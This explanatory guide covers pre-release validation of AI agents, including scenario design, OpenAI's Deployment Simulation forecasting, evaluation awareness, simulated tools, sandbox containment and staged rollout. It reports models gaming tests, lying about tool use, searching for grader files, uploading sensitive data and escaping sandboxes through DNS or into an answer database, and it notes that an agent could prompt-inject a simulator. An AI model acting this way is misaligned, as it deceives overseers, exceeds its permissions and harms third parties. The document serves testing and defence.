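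The rules don't set fixed performance figures, so manufacturers have to justify their choice of scenarios. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance under which assessors could judge coverage by operating environment, driving behaviour, type of scenario and rules of the road. It acknowledged that no single criterion is enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). A hundred scenarios set on rainy nights, for example, could all involve the same left turn. DGITM (2025) describes a sensible compromise in the European and UN work, which combines about ten essential scenarios, required for every system, with the widest possible range of foreseeable situations. The shop could likewise run the same ten core scenarios on every new version of its agent and vary the rest.

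### Where scenarios come from

Old emails and other logs show which requests are common and how customers word them, and testers can replay some of those requests. But Lin and colleagues point out that somebody decides which events to log. Logs also cover only the people the old service reached. If Polish customers gave up because the shop replied in German, the shop has no record of what they would have asked.

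Incident records contain real failures. US crash reports can be incomplete, unverified or duplicated, so they are a poor basis for calculating rates. These defects matter less when choosing scenarios, because a crash recorded twice is still worth testing. Records also leave out failures nobody noticed, which is a more serious problem. Near misses help fill this gap because they are more common. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study of a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The shop's near misses would be the mistakes that clerks caught before any money moved.

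User research can show how people's habits change once they have the system. Schwartz and Waters argue that scripted tests leave out the variety of real users, and that the studies that capture it are usually small and local. They cite a workplace study in which employees using generative AI juggled more tasks and found their work more fragmented. Testing prompts and replies would not reveal this. The shop's customers might start sending five or six emails to argue a point once they get answers in seconds. Watching 30 customers would probably show this, but would probably miss a problem that affects one in 10,000.

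Hazard analysis starts from the system. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how engineers identify a possible weakness and the conditions that would expose it, then write a scenario with those conditions. For the shop, the weakness might be that the agent can't tell whether a payment went through. This method can find a failure before it harms anyone, but it depends on engineers understanding how the system works. Japan raised that problem with the UN's working group in October 2026, in a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. When a single AI model does the whole driving task, engineers have a limited view of how it makes decisions and may be unable to reproduce a fault. Engineers analysing a language-model agent face much the same difficulty.

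Domain experts know the rules and the awkward exceptions, but they tend to describe the work as it should happen and the problems they remember. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for turning what experts know into scenarios. The researchers, from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, spoke to 17 experts from US financial services, usually for about an hour and in groups of two to four. Each discussion followed a worksheet covering the use case, sector, users (including people affected indirectly, such as loan applicants), intended outcomes, expected good and bad effects, and measures of performance.

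The experts supplied six use cases: cyber defence, developer productivity, gathering evidence of financial crime, filing suspicious activity reports, writing credit memos and supporting call-centre staff. The researchers then used Claude Sonnet 4 to expand these in three steps:

1. The model wrote a title and a one-sentence description for each scenario.
2. It added the users, intended outcomes, benefits, risks and measures, with a NIST list of generative AI risks as a reference.
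3. It wrote a story of someone using the system and an objective for the evaluators, who in this case were red teamers.

Two researchers checked all the output after each step and adjusted the prompts where necessary. This produced 107 scenarios, or about 18 per use case. Checking the titles first was sensible because a reviewer could discard an unrealistic idea before the model wrote a full story from it.

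The experts discussed only internal uses, so no use case resembles an agent that deals directly with customers. They came from large banks and an industry nonprofit, and several noted that smaller institutions depend more on vendors. The risks came mainly from one NIST document. Choong and colleagues wrote a rubric for judging whether a scenario is ready to use, but had not formally tested it with experts. They had not yet run an AI system through the scenarios, so there is no evidence that these find more faults than a list a manager could write quickly. The scenarios are closest to functional scenarios, and a tester would still have to choose the amounts, the records and the pass marks.

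### Covering combinations

The shop can now choose concrete values. Suppose it starts with a valid refund request and varies five factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Language | English, German, Polish, two languages mixed |
| Item | Clothing, furniture, electrical goods, sale goods |
| Photograph | None, clear, blurred, screenshot |
| Order | One item, several items, part-paid by voucher, partly refunded already |
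| Payment service | Normal, slow, refuses, pays but reports an error |

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Any two factors have 16 pairs of values, and there are ten ways to choose two factors, so there are 160 pairs in all. Each test contains ten of them, which means the shop needs at least 16 tests. These 16 are enough:

| | Clothing | Furniture | Electrical goods | Sale goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
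| **English** | No photo, one item, normal | Clear photo, voucher, pays with error | Blurred photo, partly refunded, slow | Screenshot, several items, refuses |
| **German** | Clear photo, several items, slow | No photo, partly refunded, refuses | Screenshot, voucher, normal | Blurred photo, one item, pays with error |
| **Polish** | Blurred photo, voucher, refuses | Screenshot, one item, slow | No photo, several items, pays with error | Clear photo, partly refunded, normal |
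| **Mixed** | Screenshot, partly refunded, pays with error | Blurred photo, several items, normal | Clear photo, one item, refuses | No photo, voucher, slow |

The same tests cover only 160 of the 640 possible triples, or 25%. Sixteen tests picked at random would cover about 64% of the pairs and 22% of the triples, so choosing the tests carefully greatly improves coverage of pairs but barely improves coverage of triples. Suppose the agent pays twice only when a customer writes in Polish about furniture and the payment service pays but reports an error. The shop would miss this fault because the Polish furniture test uses a slow payment service instead.

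Testing every pair of values is enough if each fault appears whenever two particular values occur together. That is often a reasonable assumption for conventional software, where a fault may lie in one rule or in the connection between two. It is riskier for a language model, which may react to any mixture of details in an email. The model's behaviour can also vary from run to run, so the shop should repeat each of the 16 tests.

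Testing so few combinations makes sense only when each test is slow or expensive. If a program can mark the results, the shop might as well run all 1,024 tests. If a clerk needs three minutes to mark each one, the full set would take about 51 hours, whereas 64 well-chosen tests would take just over three hours and cover every triple. Ten factors with four values each would give over a million combinations, but a few dozen tests could still cover every pair.

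Some values don't belong in the same table. If one kind of order were "past the deadline", the agent should refuse the refund without contacting the payment service. Four tests would then appear to cover the payment service but never reach it, so the shop should test refusals separately.

The shop should also add tests where a failure would do the most harm, because pairwise testing covers trivial and dangerous pairs equally. An obvious candidate is the fault where the payment service pays but reports an error. If the shop repeats the 12 tests without this fault, this time with the fault switched on, it will cover every triple that includes the fault, with 28 tests in total. The shop has to write individual tests for other severe cases that don't fit the five factors, such as two emails about one order that arrive at the same moment, or a widower who asks about his late wife's purchase.

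### Measuring failures and finding them

The shop can't use the share of these tests that fail to estimate how often the agent will fail in use. In a quarter of the 16 tests, the payment service pays but reports an error, which might happen in one real request in a thousand. Rare and difficult requests are useful for finding failures, but estimating a failure rate requires requests in their natural proportions, such as a random sample of recent emails. Developers of driverless cars have an even stronger reason to test dangerous situations deliberately, since measuring the death rate through ordinary driving would take hundreds of millions of miles.

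Suppose the payment service misbehaves in 1% of requests, and the agent then makes a wrong payment 4% of the time. A natural sample of 3,000 requests would include about 30 with a misbehaving service, and there is a 29% chance that none of these would lead to a wrong payment. So the shop tests 1,000 requests with a misbehaving service and 2,000 ordinary ones. It finds 40 wrong payments when the service misbehaves, enough to study their causes, and one among the ordinary requests. The raw failure rate is 41 in 3,000, or 1.4%. Weighted by each kind's share of real traffic, it is

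0.01 × 40/1,000 + 0.99 × 1/2,000 ≈ 0.0009,

or 0.9 in 1,000. That is just under the limit of 1 in 1,000 in the shop's claim, but it isn't enough to support the claim with 95% confidence. After one failure in 2,000, the true rate for ordinary requests could be as high as 2.4 in 1,000. By using a third of its tests on rare cases, the shop learned more about why the agent fails but less about the requests that make up 99% of its traffic.

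If the payment service misbehaves in 5% of requests before Christmas, the same test results imply a failure rate of 2.5 in 1,000. Even with the right shares, reweighting gives a wrong answer when the hard cases aren't typical of their kind. For example, the agent may fail on 4% of the most confusing payment errors a tester can think of, but on only 1% of real ones. Cases found by searching for failures can't be turned into a rate with any weight, because the search keeps only the cases that fail. Reweighting also can't make up for a kind of request that the shop didn't test. It is safest to keep a random sample for measuring the rate and a separate set of hard cases for finding and repairing faults.

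### Situations nobody thought of

A list of scenarios can include only what its writers thought of, and even a thorough search of combinations won't find what they missed. For example, none of the 1,024 combinations includes two emails about the same order.

Testers can use a program to generate scenarios, including some they would not have expected, but only within limits that people set. A program that varies the position of obstacles can find a dangerous layout, but not a danger unrelated to layout. A language model can suggest a wider range of scenarios, though its suggestions still depend on someone's description of the use case.

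Another way to find missing scenarios is to involve people who didn't write the list. A proposal in the UN work, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let an approval authority or its technical service identify situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. Assessors could also vary the conditions up to and beyond the edge of the operational design domain. The shop can do this easily by asking clerks who didn't help write the list what is missing from it.

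The best way to find gaps in a list of scenarios is to check it against real requests. For example, a shop can take 300 recent emails that the list's authors haven't seen and count how many fit none of the scenarios. If 12 don't fit, the list misses about 4% of requests, and the shop can add scenarios for them. If all 300 fit, the rule of three puts the missing share below 1%, with about 95% confidence. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* suggests a similar use of driving logs as future work. The check can overlook gaps, since the people doing it may force an odd email into a familiar category. Even if the list misses only 1% of requests, a shop that receives 10,000 a day would get 100 that fit no scenario, and any of them could involve a serious failure.

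The objection is therefore right that passing every scenario on a list doesn't prove a system safe, but it is a weaker argument against having a list, because a random sample of ordinary size will also miss most rare situations. How much a missing scenario matters depends partly on what the system does with a request it wasn't designed for. A driverless car outside its domain has to stop safely, and the refund agent can pass the request to a clerk. The shop can test this with 50 requests from outside its claim, such as emails in Czech or questions about an order from five years ago. If the agent passes 45 of them to a clerk, it has wrongly acted on the other five.

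## Simulating the deployment environment before release

An organisation with records of earlier use can test a new model on those records as well as on written scenarios. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method replays recent conversations to a model before its release and counts how often the model misbehaves. OpenAI introduced the method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give a full report of the experiments in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

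### How the method works

1. **Sample recent conversations.** The developer picks users' messages at random from recent use of the current model and keeps everything that came before each one.
2. **Remove the old reply.** It deletes the current model's answer to that message and the rest of the conversation.
3. **Generate the new model's reply.** The new model answers the same message in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
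4. **Look for new faults.** An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. **Estimate rates.** The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each, and counts. If 30 of 200,000 replies misstate what a tool did, the forecast is 15 per 100,000.
6. **Compare with real use.** After release, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations.

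The last step is unusual. Later events can show that a forecast of 15 per 100,000 was wrong, but they can't contradict a score of 92% on a set of hard prompts, because that score doesn't predict any particular rate in use. The sample is also random, so the results need no reweighting.

The simulation covers only one reply. If the new model asks the user a needless question, nobody answers it, so the developer doesn't learn how the conversation would have continued. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably improve their estimates.

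The online shop could use the same method when its supplier offers a new model. A month of old emails gives it 300,000 cases. If a program can check the new model's replies and none contains a data leak, that is enough to support the shop's limit on leaks. Before its first release, the shop has no earlier agent, but it can use emails that clerks answered and remove the clerks' replies. Customers may write differently to a machine, so those forecasts would be less reliable.

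### How well the forecasts matched real use

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying details. The researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so their main results apply to ordinary chat.

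The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered the rates of 20 kinds of fault. Eleven were harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others were misleading behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply, so any errors it made affect both the forecasts and the rates measured in deployment.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One assumes each fault will be as common as in the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's hard-prompt tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover nine of the kinds of harmful content. Across three changes of model, the real rates of these nine faults rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and the hard-prompt tests did so in seven.

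In one of the 13 cases, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 19.7 for GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted a fall from 26.1 to 14.3. On the hard prompts, however, the failure rate rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, which would have suggested that the new model was worse.

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the simulation's lead comes from five of them. Three of the five concern extremist content, where no model had failed any hard prompt, so the hard-prompt tests predicted no change and the researchers counted that as an error. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the hard-prompt tests nine times, both little better than chance. The simulation seems better than the hard-prompt tests at detecting large changes, but not small ones.

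The size of the forecasts was also fairly good. According to OpenAI, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a fault with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically get a forecast of 15 or about 7. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 include some much larger errors, as this selection from the published figures shows (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
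|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that nothing would change. It came closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better for eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. This advantage is of limited use before release, because a developer doesn't yet know which rates will change.

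The developer does know which forecasts differ from the previous rate. In the published figures, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of 1.5 or more. Five were right about the direction of change, but the other three, for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, predicted a fall where the rate rose. A developer should therefore treat a large predicted change as a reason to investigate, not as a reliable number. Still, the simulation did give a warning about lying about tools, which roughly tripled, and assuming that the previous rate will continue can never give such a warning.

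A developer can remove some of the simulation's error by comparing the new model's simulated rate with that of a model already deployed. The simulation gave GPT-5.2 a harassment rate of 37.6, well below its real rate of 56.0, so it probably missed some harassment for both models. The new model's simulated rate was 36.5, about 3% lower than GPT-5.2's. Reducing GPT-5.2's real rate by the same proportion gives a forecast of about 54, which is much closer than 36.5 to the new model's real rate of 63.4. This correction also improves the forecasts for hateful content, self-harm and violence, but it worsens those for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing.

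### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Since the model and the mix of conversations were the same as in real use, any large remaining difference had to come from the simulated setting. They found that the setting caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced the real setting perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies through different software from the real product, a mismatch OpenAI has since corrected.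 This explanation is plausible, but only forecasts for later releases can confirm it.

The rest of the error came from changes in what users ask. For the median fault, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts during those weeks. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better. The shop should likewise replay last month's emails, except before Christmas, when last December's are probably a better guide.

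The search for new faults has had only one real test, calculator hacking, which is the only new kind of misaligned behaviour that the researchers know of in these releases. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and they found it when they later audited a simulated deployment of that model. This is encouraging, but the fault was fairly common and they already knew it existed. For GPT-5.4, they looked through real conversations and concluded that no new kind occurred more often than about 3 times per 100,000. They assumed, without testing it, that the audit detects every kind of fault that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

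### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness could make any forecast wrong, so Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to label each complete conversation as real use or a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for "metagaming" (reasoning about how someone will grade or supervise it).

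| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The first row is good evidence that replayed conversations lack the obvious signs of a test, because the detector relied mainly on such signs, including exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py". But the row doesn't measure behaviour. The detector was asked directly whether a finished conversation was a test, whereas a model may complete a task without ever reasoning about that question. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, for example, the detector labelled every run a test, but the model's reasoning showed metagaming in only 29% of them.

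The comparison also left out one possible clue, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. A new model has to continue from its predecessor's replies, and it might detect that they differ from its own writing.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two models to avoid covert actions such as lying or withholding information. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions by the o3 model dropped from 13.0% to 0.4% in tests. Covert actions became more common when the researchers deleted remarks about being tested from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. The models may therefore have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests, and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*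 (2025) acknowledges that this awareness may have affected the results. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research writes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that some models searched for files such as "grader.py" during tests.

A more recent study found the opposite effect. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes work by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with roughly similar cases from real use of Codex. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. References to an evaluation appeared in their reasoning in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases.

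The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because a model that mistakes a warning for a planted attack has reason to ignore it. Test cases only roughly matched real ones, and the runs where models guessed wrongly may also have been harder in other ways. But if a model's awareness of being tested can either raise or lower its score, a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in this test also tended to do better in real use, so scores can still help to compare models.

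The 5.1% figure may already be out of date. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In December 2026, OpenAI warned that a setting that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, even in Deployment Simulation. Developers should therefore repeat the detector test for every release, using the new model as the detector.

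### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on the state of files and services at that moment. The developer usually can't recreate all of those states, and an unreleased agent tested on the live systems could delete files or leak data.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator writes the reply that the real tool would probably have given. They gave it four aids:

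- the record of the original session, so that an identical command gets an identical reply and a failed connection fails again;
- a copy of the program's code as it was at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands that need no network;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and replies;
- read-only access to some network services.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave a detector built on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one in 11.6% of comparisons without the aids and 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in real use.

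These are good results for a difficult problem, but they show less than the chat results do. The researchers used only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code, and these may be easier to simulate than work spread over many outside services. A stronger detector might also notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. Most importantly, it is easier to reproduce the behaviour of a model already in use than to forecast how a new one will behave. The paper gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent but does not report the rates later observed.

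OpenAI has nevertheless used the method before releases. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that about once in every 400 simulated coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. GPT-5.5 did so far less often. OpenAI described the absolute number as low. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, a company whose staff run 4,000 such tasks a day would see about ten incidents daily.

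For the shop's payment service, an ordinary test copy is better than a language model's imitation because it keeps balances consistent. A language model might confirm an €80 refund and then show an unchanged account balance. Simulated replies make more sense for systems the shop can't copy, such as a courier's tracking service.

### Testing with public conversations

Outside researchers rarely have access to a developer's conversations, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. WildChat's makers gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older OpenAI models in return for permission to publish the chats.

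In the paper on the method, forecasts made with WildChat were worse than those made with OpenAI's recent data but still informative, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 rather than 1.75. Forecasts made with WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misleading behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

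WildChat is much less suitable for agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely related to agents' work, such as misrepresenting what the model has completed. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They admit that GPT-5.4 may have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

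A business that already uses a language model has an advantage over these researchers because it has its own recent conversations. It can replay them to several suppliers' models before choosing one, if customer consent and its contracts allow. WildChat is more useful to regulators and universities, which have no such records.

### What replayed conversations cannot forecast

The clearest limit of simulating deployment is that it can miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure happens once in ten million conversations and the developer replays a million, there is only about a 10% chance that it will appear at all. If it does appear, it may look like a single odd reply among many. Developers still need deliberate attacks and hard scenarios to test for such failures.

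A larger sample of old conversations doesn't solve the problem of new uses, because it contains only what people asked of the old model. If the new model can work alone for days, or has a tool its predecessor lacked, nobody has yet written the requests that would reveal its faults. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model designed to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing evaluations had not caught this. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, and restored access under monitoring. The shop would have the same problem if it let its agent handle exchanges as well as refunds, since it could learn little from past refund requests about how exchanges go wrong.

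OpenAI also invented the method, ran the trials, supplied the grader and sells the models. Williams and colleagues took some precautions against bias. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They then found and corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, even though each correction made their method look worse.

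The record of these changes shows that one of the results is fragile. The forecasts registered before release did not clearly beat the hard-prompt tests (p = 0.13, where p is the chance of an advantage at least this large if the two were equally good). The April forecasts did (p = 0.006), but in the corrected analysis the advantage was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this last result should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. In addition, nine of the 13 large changes in the comparison of directions come from earlier releases, for which OpenAI ran the simulation only after the models were in use.

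No independent replication of the forecasting study had turned up by early December 2026. A replication would need another company's private conversations, or outsiders with access to OpenAI's. Outside access became more likely on 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors will get some of the internal resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including evaluation data. Apollo Research, one of the four, plans to publish a report on evaluations and internal deployment, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not unfavourable findings. None of the announced assessments is specifically a repeat of the forecasting study.

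### The conflict between realism and containment

A realistic test gives an agent working tools, plausible data and network access, each of which also lets it affect the real world. Removing them reduces the harm the agent can do, but it also causes error messages that a real user would never see, and these may change the agent's behaviour and reveal the test.

Several incidents in 2026 showed that the danger is real. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, with their usual safeguards removed, escaped from their isolated environment. They broke into a database that held the test answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* also describes an unreleased model that got onto the internet and published its benchmark results despite instructions to keep them private.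 Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model in training reached the internet through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the service that turns website names into network addresses.

A tester can derive a set of requirements from these cases:

| Requirement | Reason | How the shop could check it |
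|---|---|---|
| No route to live systems, including through DNS | One model got out through a DNS mistake | Try to reach an outside address from inside the environment by every available means |
| Limits that software enforces, not just instructions | One model ignored an instruction to keep results private | Order the agent to break each limit and see whether the environment stops it |
| No real passwords, money or customer details | An agent that escapes with valid passwords can do much more harm | Try every password in the test copy on the live service |
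| Answers and grading programs out of the agent's reach | The hacked database held the test's answers | Search everything the agent can read for the expected results |
| An alarm, and a person who can stop the test | Any barrier may fail | Stage an escape and time the response |

The last requirement depends on speed. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI built that system after the incident, so the replay is a weak test of how it would handle an unfamiliar one. The September case is better evidence, because the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. But an agent can send thousands of emails in 18 minutes, so an alarm can't replace the barriers.

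OpenAI has since decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes restricted environments that run in virtual machines on a network cut off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out. This testing matters because barriers that held against one model may not hold against a more capable one.

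Simulated tools ease the conflict but don't remove it. They give the agent believable replies without touching a live system, but one of the four aids gives the simulator read-only access to network services, and even a request to read a page can carry stolen data in its URL. The simulator is also a language model that reads whatever the agent writes, so a capable agent might manipulate it through prompt injection. A tester who uses this aid should attack the simulator too, or give it saved copies of pages instead of a connection.

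When a test can't be both realistic and contained, containment should come first. A less realistic test gives a less accurate forecast, which the developer can allow for and later correct, but an escape harms people who never agreed to take part. The shop's agent is far less dangerous than a model being tested for hacking, so a separate network, a copy of the payment service and invented customers are probably enough. The shop can add realism with little effort, for instance by giving its invented customers ordinary names, uneven amounts and order histories that match their emails.

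## Trial in live use, the release decision and renewed validation

The shop needs to try its refund agent on the live systems to learn how it will handle new emails there, because the earlier tests used invented customers and a copy of the payment service. It can run a silent trial, in which the agent processes live requests but its outputs affect nobody. It can also use a staged release, which gives the agent a small share of requests and increases that share if the measurements allow. To compare a new agent with the old one, the shop can run an A/B test.

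| Method | What it can expose | Who bears the risk | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Errors on current requests, late or missing data, number of alerts | Nobody is harmed by the outputs, but people the model could have helped get no benefit | How people respond, what follows from an action |
| Staged release | Real consequences, customers' replies, trouble between live systems | Customers in the released share | Rare or slow faults, attackers who wait for the full release |
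| A/B test | Whether the new version changes what the shop measures | Customers who get the worse version | Any harm outside those measures |

### Silent trials

Tuttle and colleagues ran a silent trial of the Epic sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals before staff received any of its alerts. The trial showed how many false alerts staff would have received and how badly muting repeat alerts would have worked. It couldn't show whether nurses would have acted on the alerts or whether patients would have been better off.

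In a silent trial of the refund agent, clerks still handle every email while the agent receives a copy and records what it would do. The agent would process 3,000 requests in about seven hours, but the shop should spread them over several weeks because one day's emails are a poor sample. The trial is realistic only until the agent's first action. If the agent decides to pay €80, the shop has to block the payment, so the agent never encounters a real refusal or delay from the payment service. It also never receives the angry second email that a customer might have sent in response to its reply.

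### How long a staged release takes

A 1% release gives the agent 100 requests a day, so it needs 30 days to reach the 3,000 clean cases that support a limit of 1 wrong payment in 1,000. A 10% release needs three days. If the agent is much worse than the earlier tests suggested and makes a wrong payment on 1 request in 100, it will have made about 30 wrong payments by the 3,000th request in either release. The smaller release therefore doesn't reduce the total harm if the shop waits until the end to check the results.

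The 1% release reduces the harm done before anyone notices a fault. If the shop discovers wrong payments only when it reconciles its accounts each week, the 10% release will have made about 70 of them by then, costing €10,500 at €150 each. The 1% release will have made seven, costing €1,050. The 1% release also runs more slowly, so it includes several weekends and the end of a month. It is easier to staff as well, because at three minutes a case, clerks need five hours a day to mark every result, compared with 50 hours a day for the 10% release.

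Neither release provides much evidence about data leaks. Putting an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the leak rate requires 300,000 cases without a leak, which would take more than eight years to collect in the 1% release and 300 days in the 10% release.

The shop should choose the released share at random. If it starts with English emails or volunteers, it will measure the agent only on those. It should also randomize by customer rather than by email, so that someone who writes three times gets the same version each time.

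An A/B test can need many more cases because it measures the difference between two small rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 2% to 1%, the shop needs about 2,300 requests in each group. For a fall in wrong payments from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, it needs about 47,000 in each, which takes 47 days if each group gets a tenth of all requests. A larger test doesn't help if the shop measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

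### Stopping and rollback rules

The shop should write its stopping rules before the release, because once the agent is live, people will be tempted to explain bad results away. For a stage of 6,300 requests, the rules might be:

- After one confirmed data leak, switch the agent off and send all requests to clerks.
- After the third wrong payment, end the stage and return its requests to clerks.
- If the agent passes more than a fifth of requests to clerks, keep the share where it is until someone has found out why.

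The second rule follows from the plan that allows two failures in 6,300 requests. An agent that makes a wrong payment on 1 request in 100 will make its third wrong payment after about 300 requests on average. That is three days into a 1% release, or about seven hours into a 10% release.

Stopping early after the third failure doesn't weaken the evidence, because the agent can no longer pass. But extending the trial after a disappointing result makes it easier for a bad agent to pass. Suppose the shop plans 3,000 requests, but continues to 4,740 if there is one failure and to 6,300 if there are two. Any one of these tests would be valid if the shop had chosen it in advance, but using them one after another would pass an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

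A rollback also needs someone who can switch the agent off without calling a meeting, and a practised procedure for returning to the previous setup. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. At full release, the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a day, and a shop that has dismissed its clerks has nobody to take them over. Switching the agent off doesn't correct the mistakes it has already made, so the plan should also cover how the shop will find the affected customers and put things right.

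### Judging a validation report

The person who decides on release often has to rely on someone else's report. It helps to compare the report's claim with the evidence line by line. If the claim covers Polish emails with photographs but the testers used English text, the evidence supports only a narrower claim.

A claim based on a test result can easily be too broad. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, describes a test the company built to check whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

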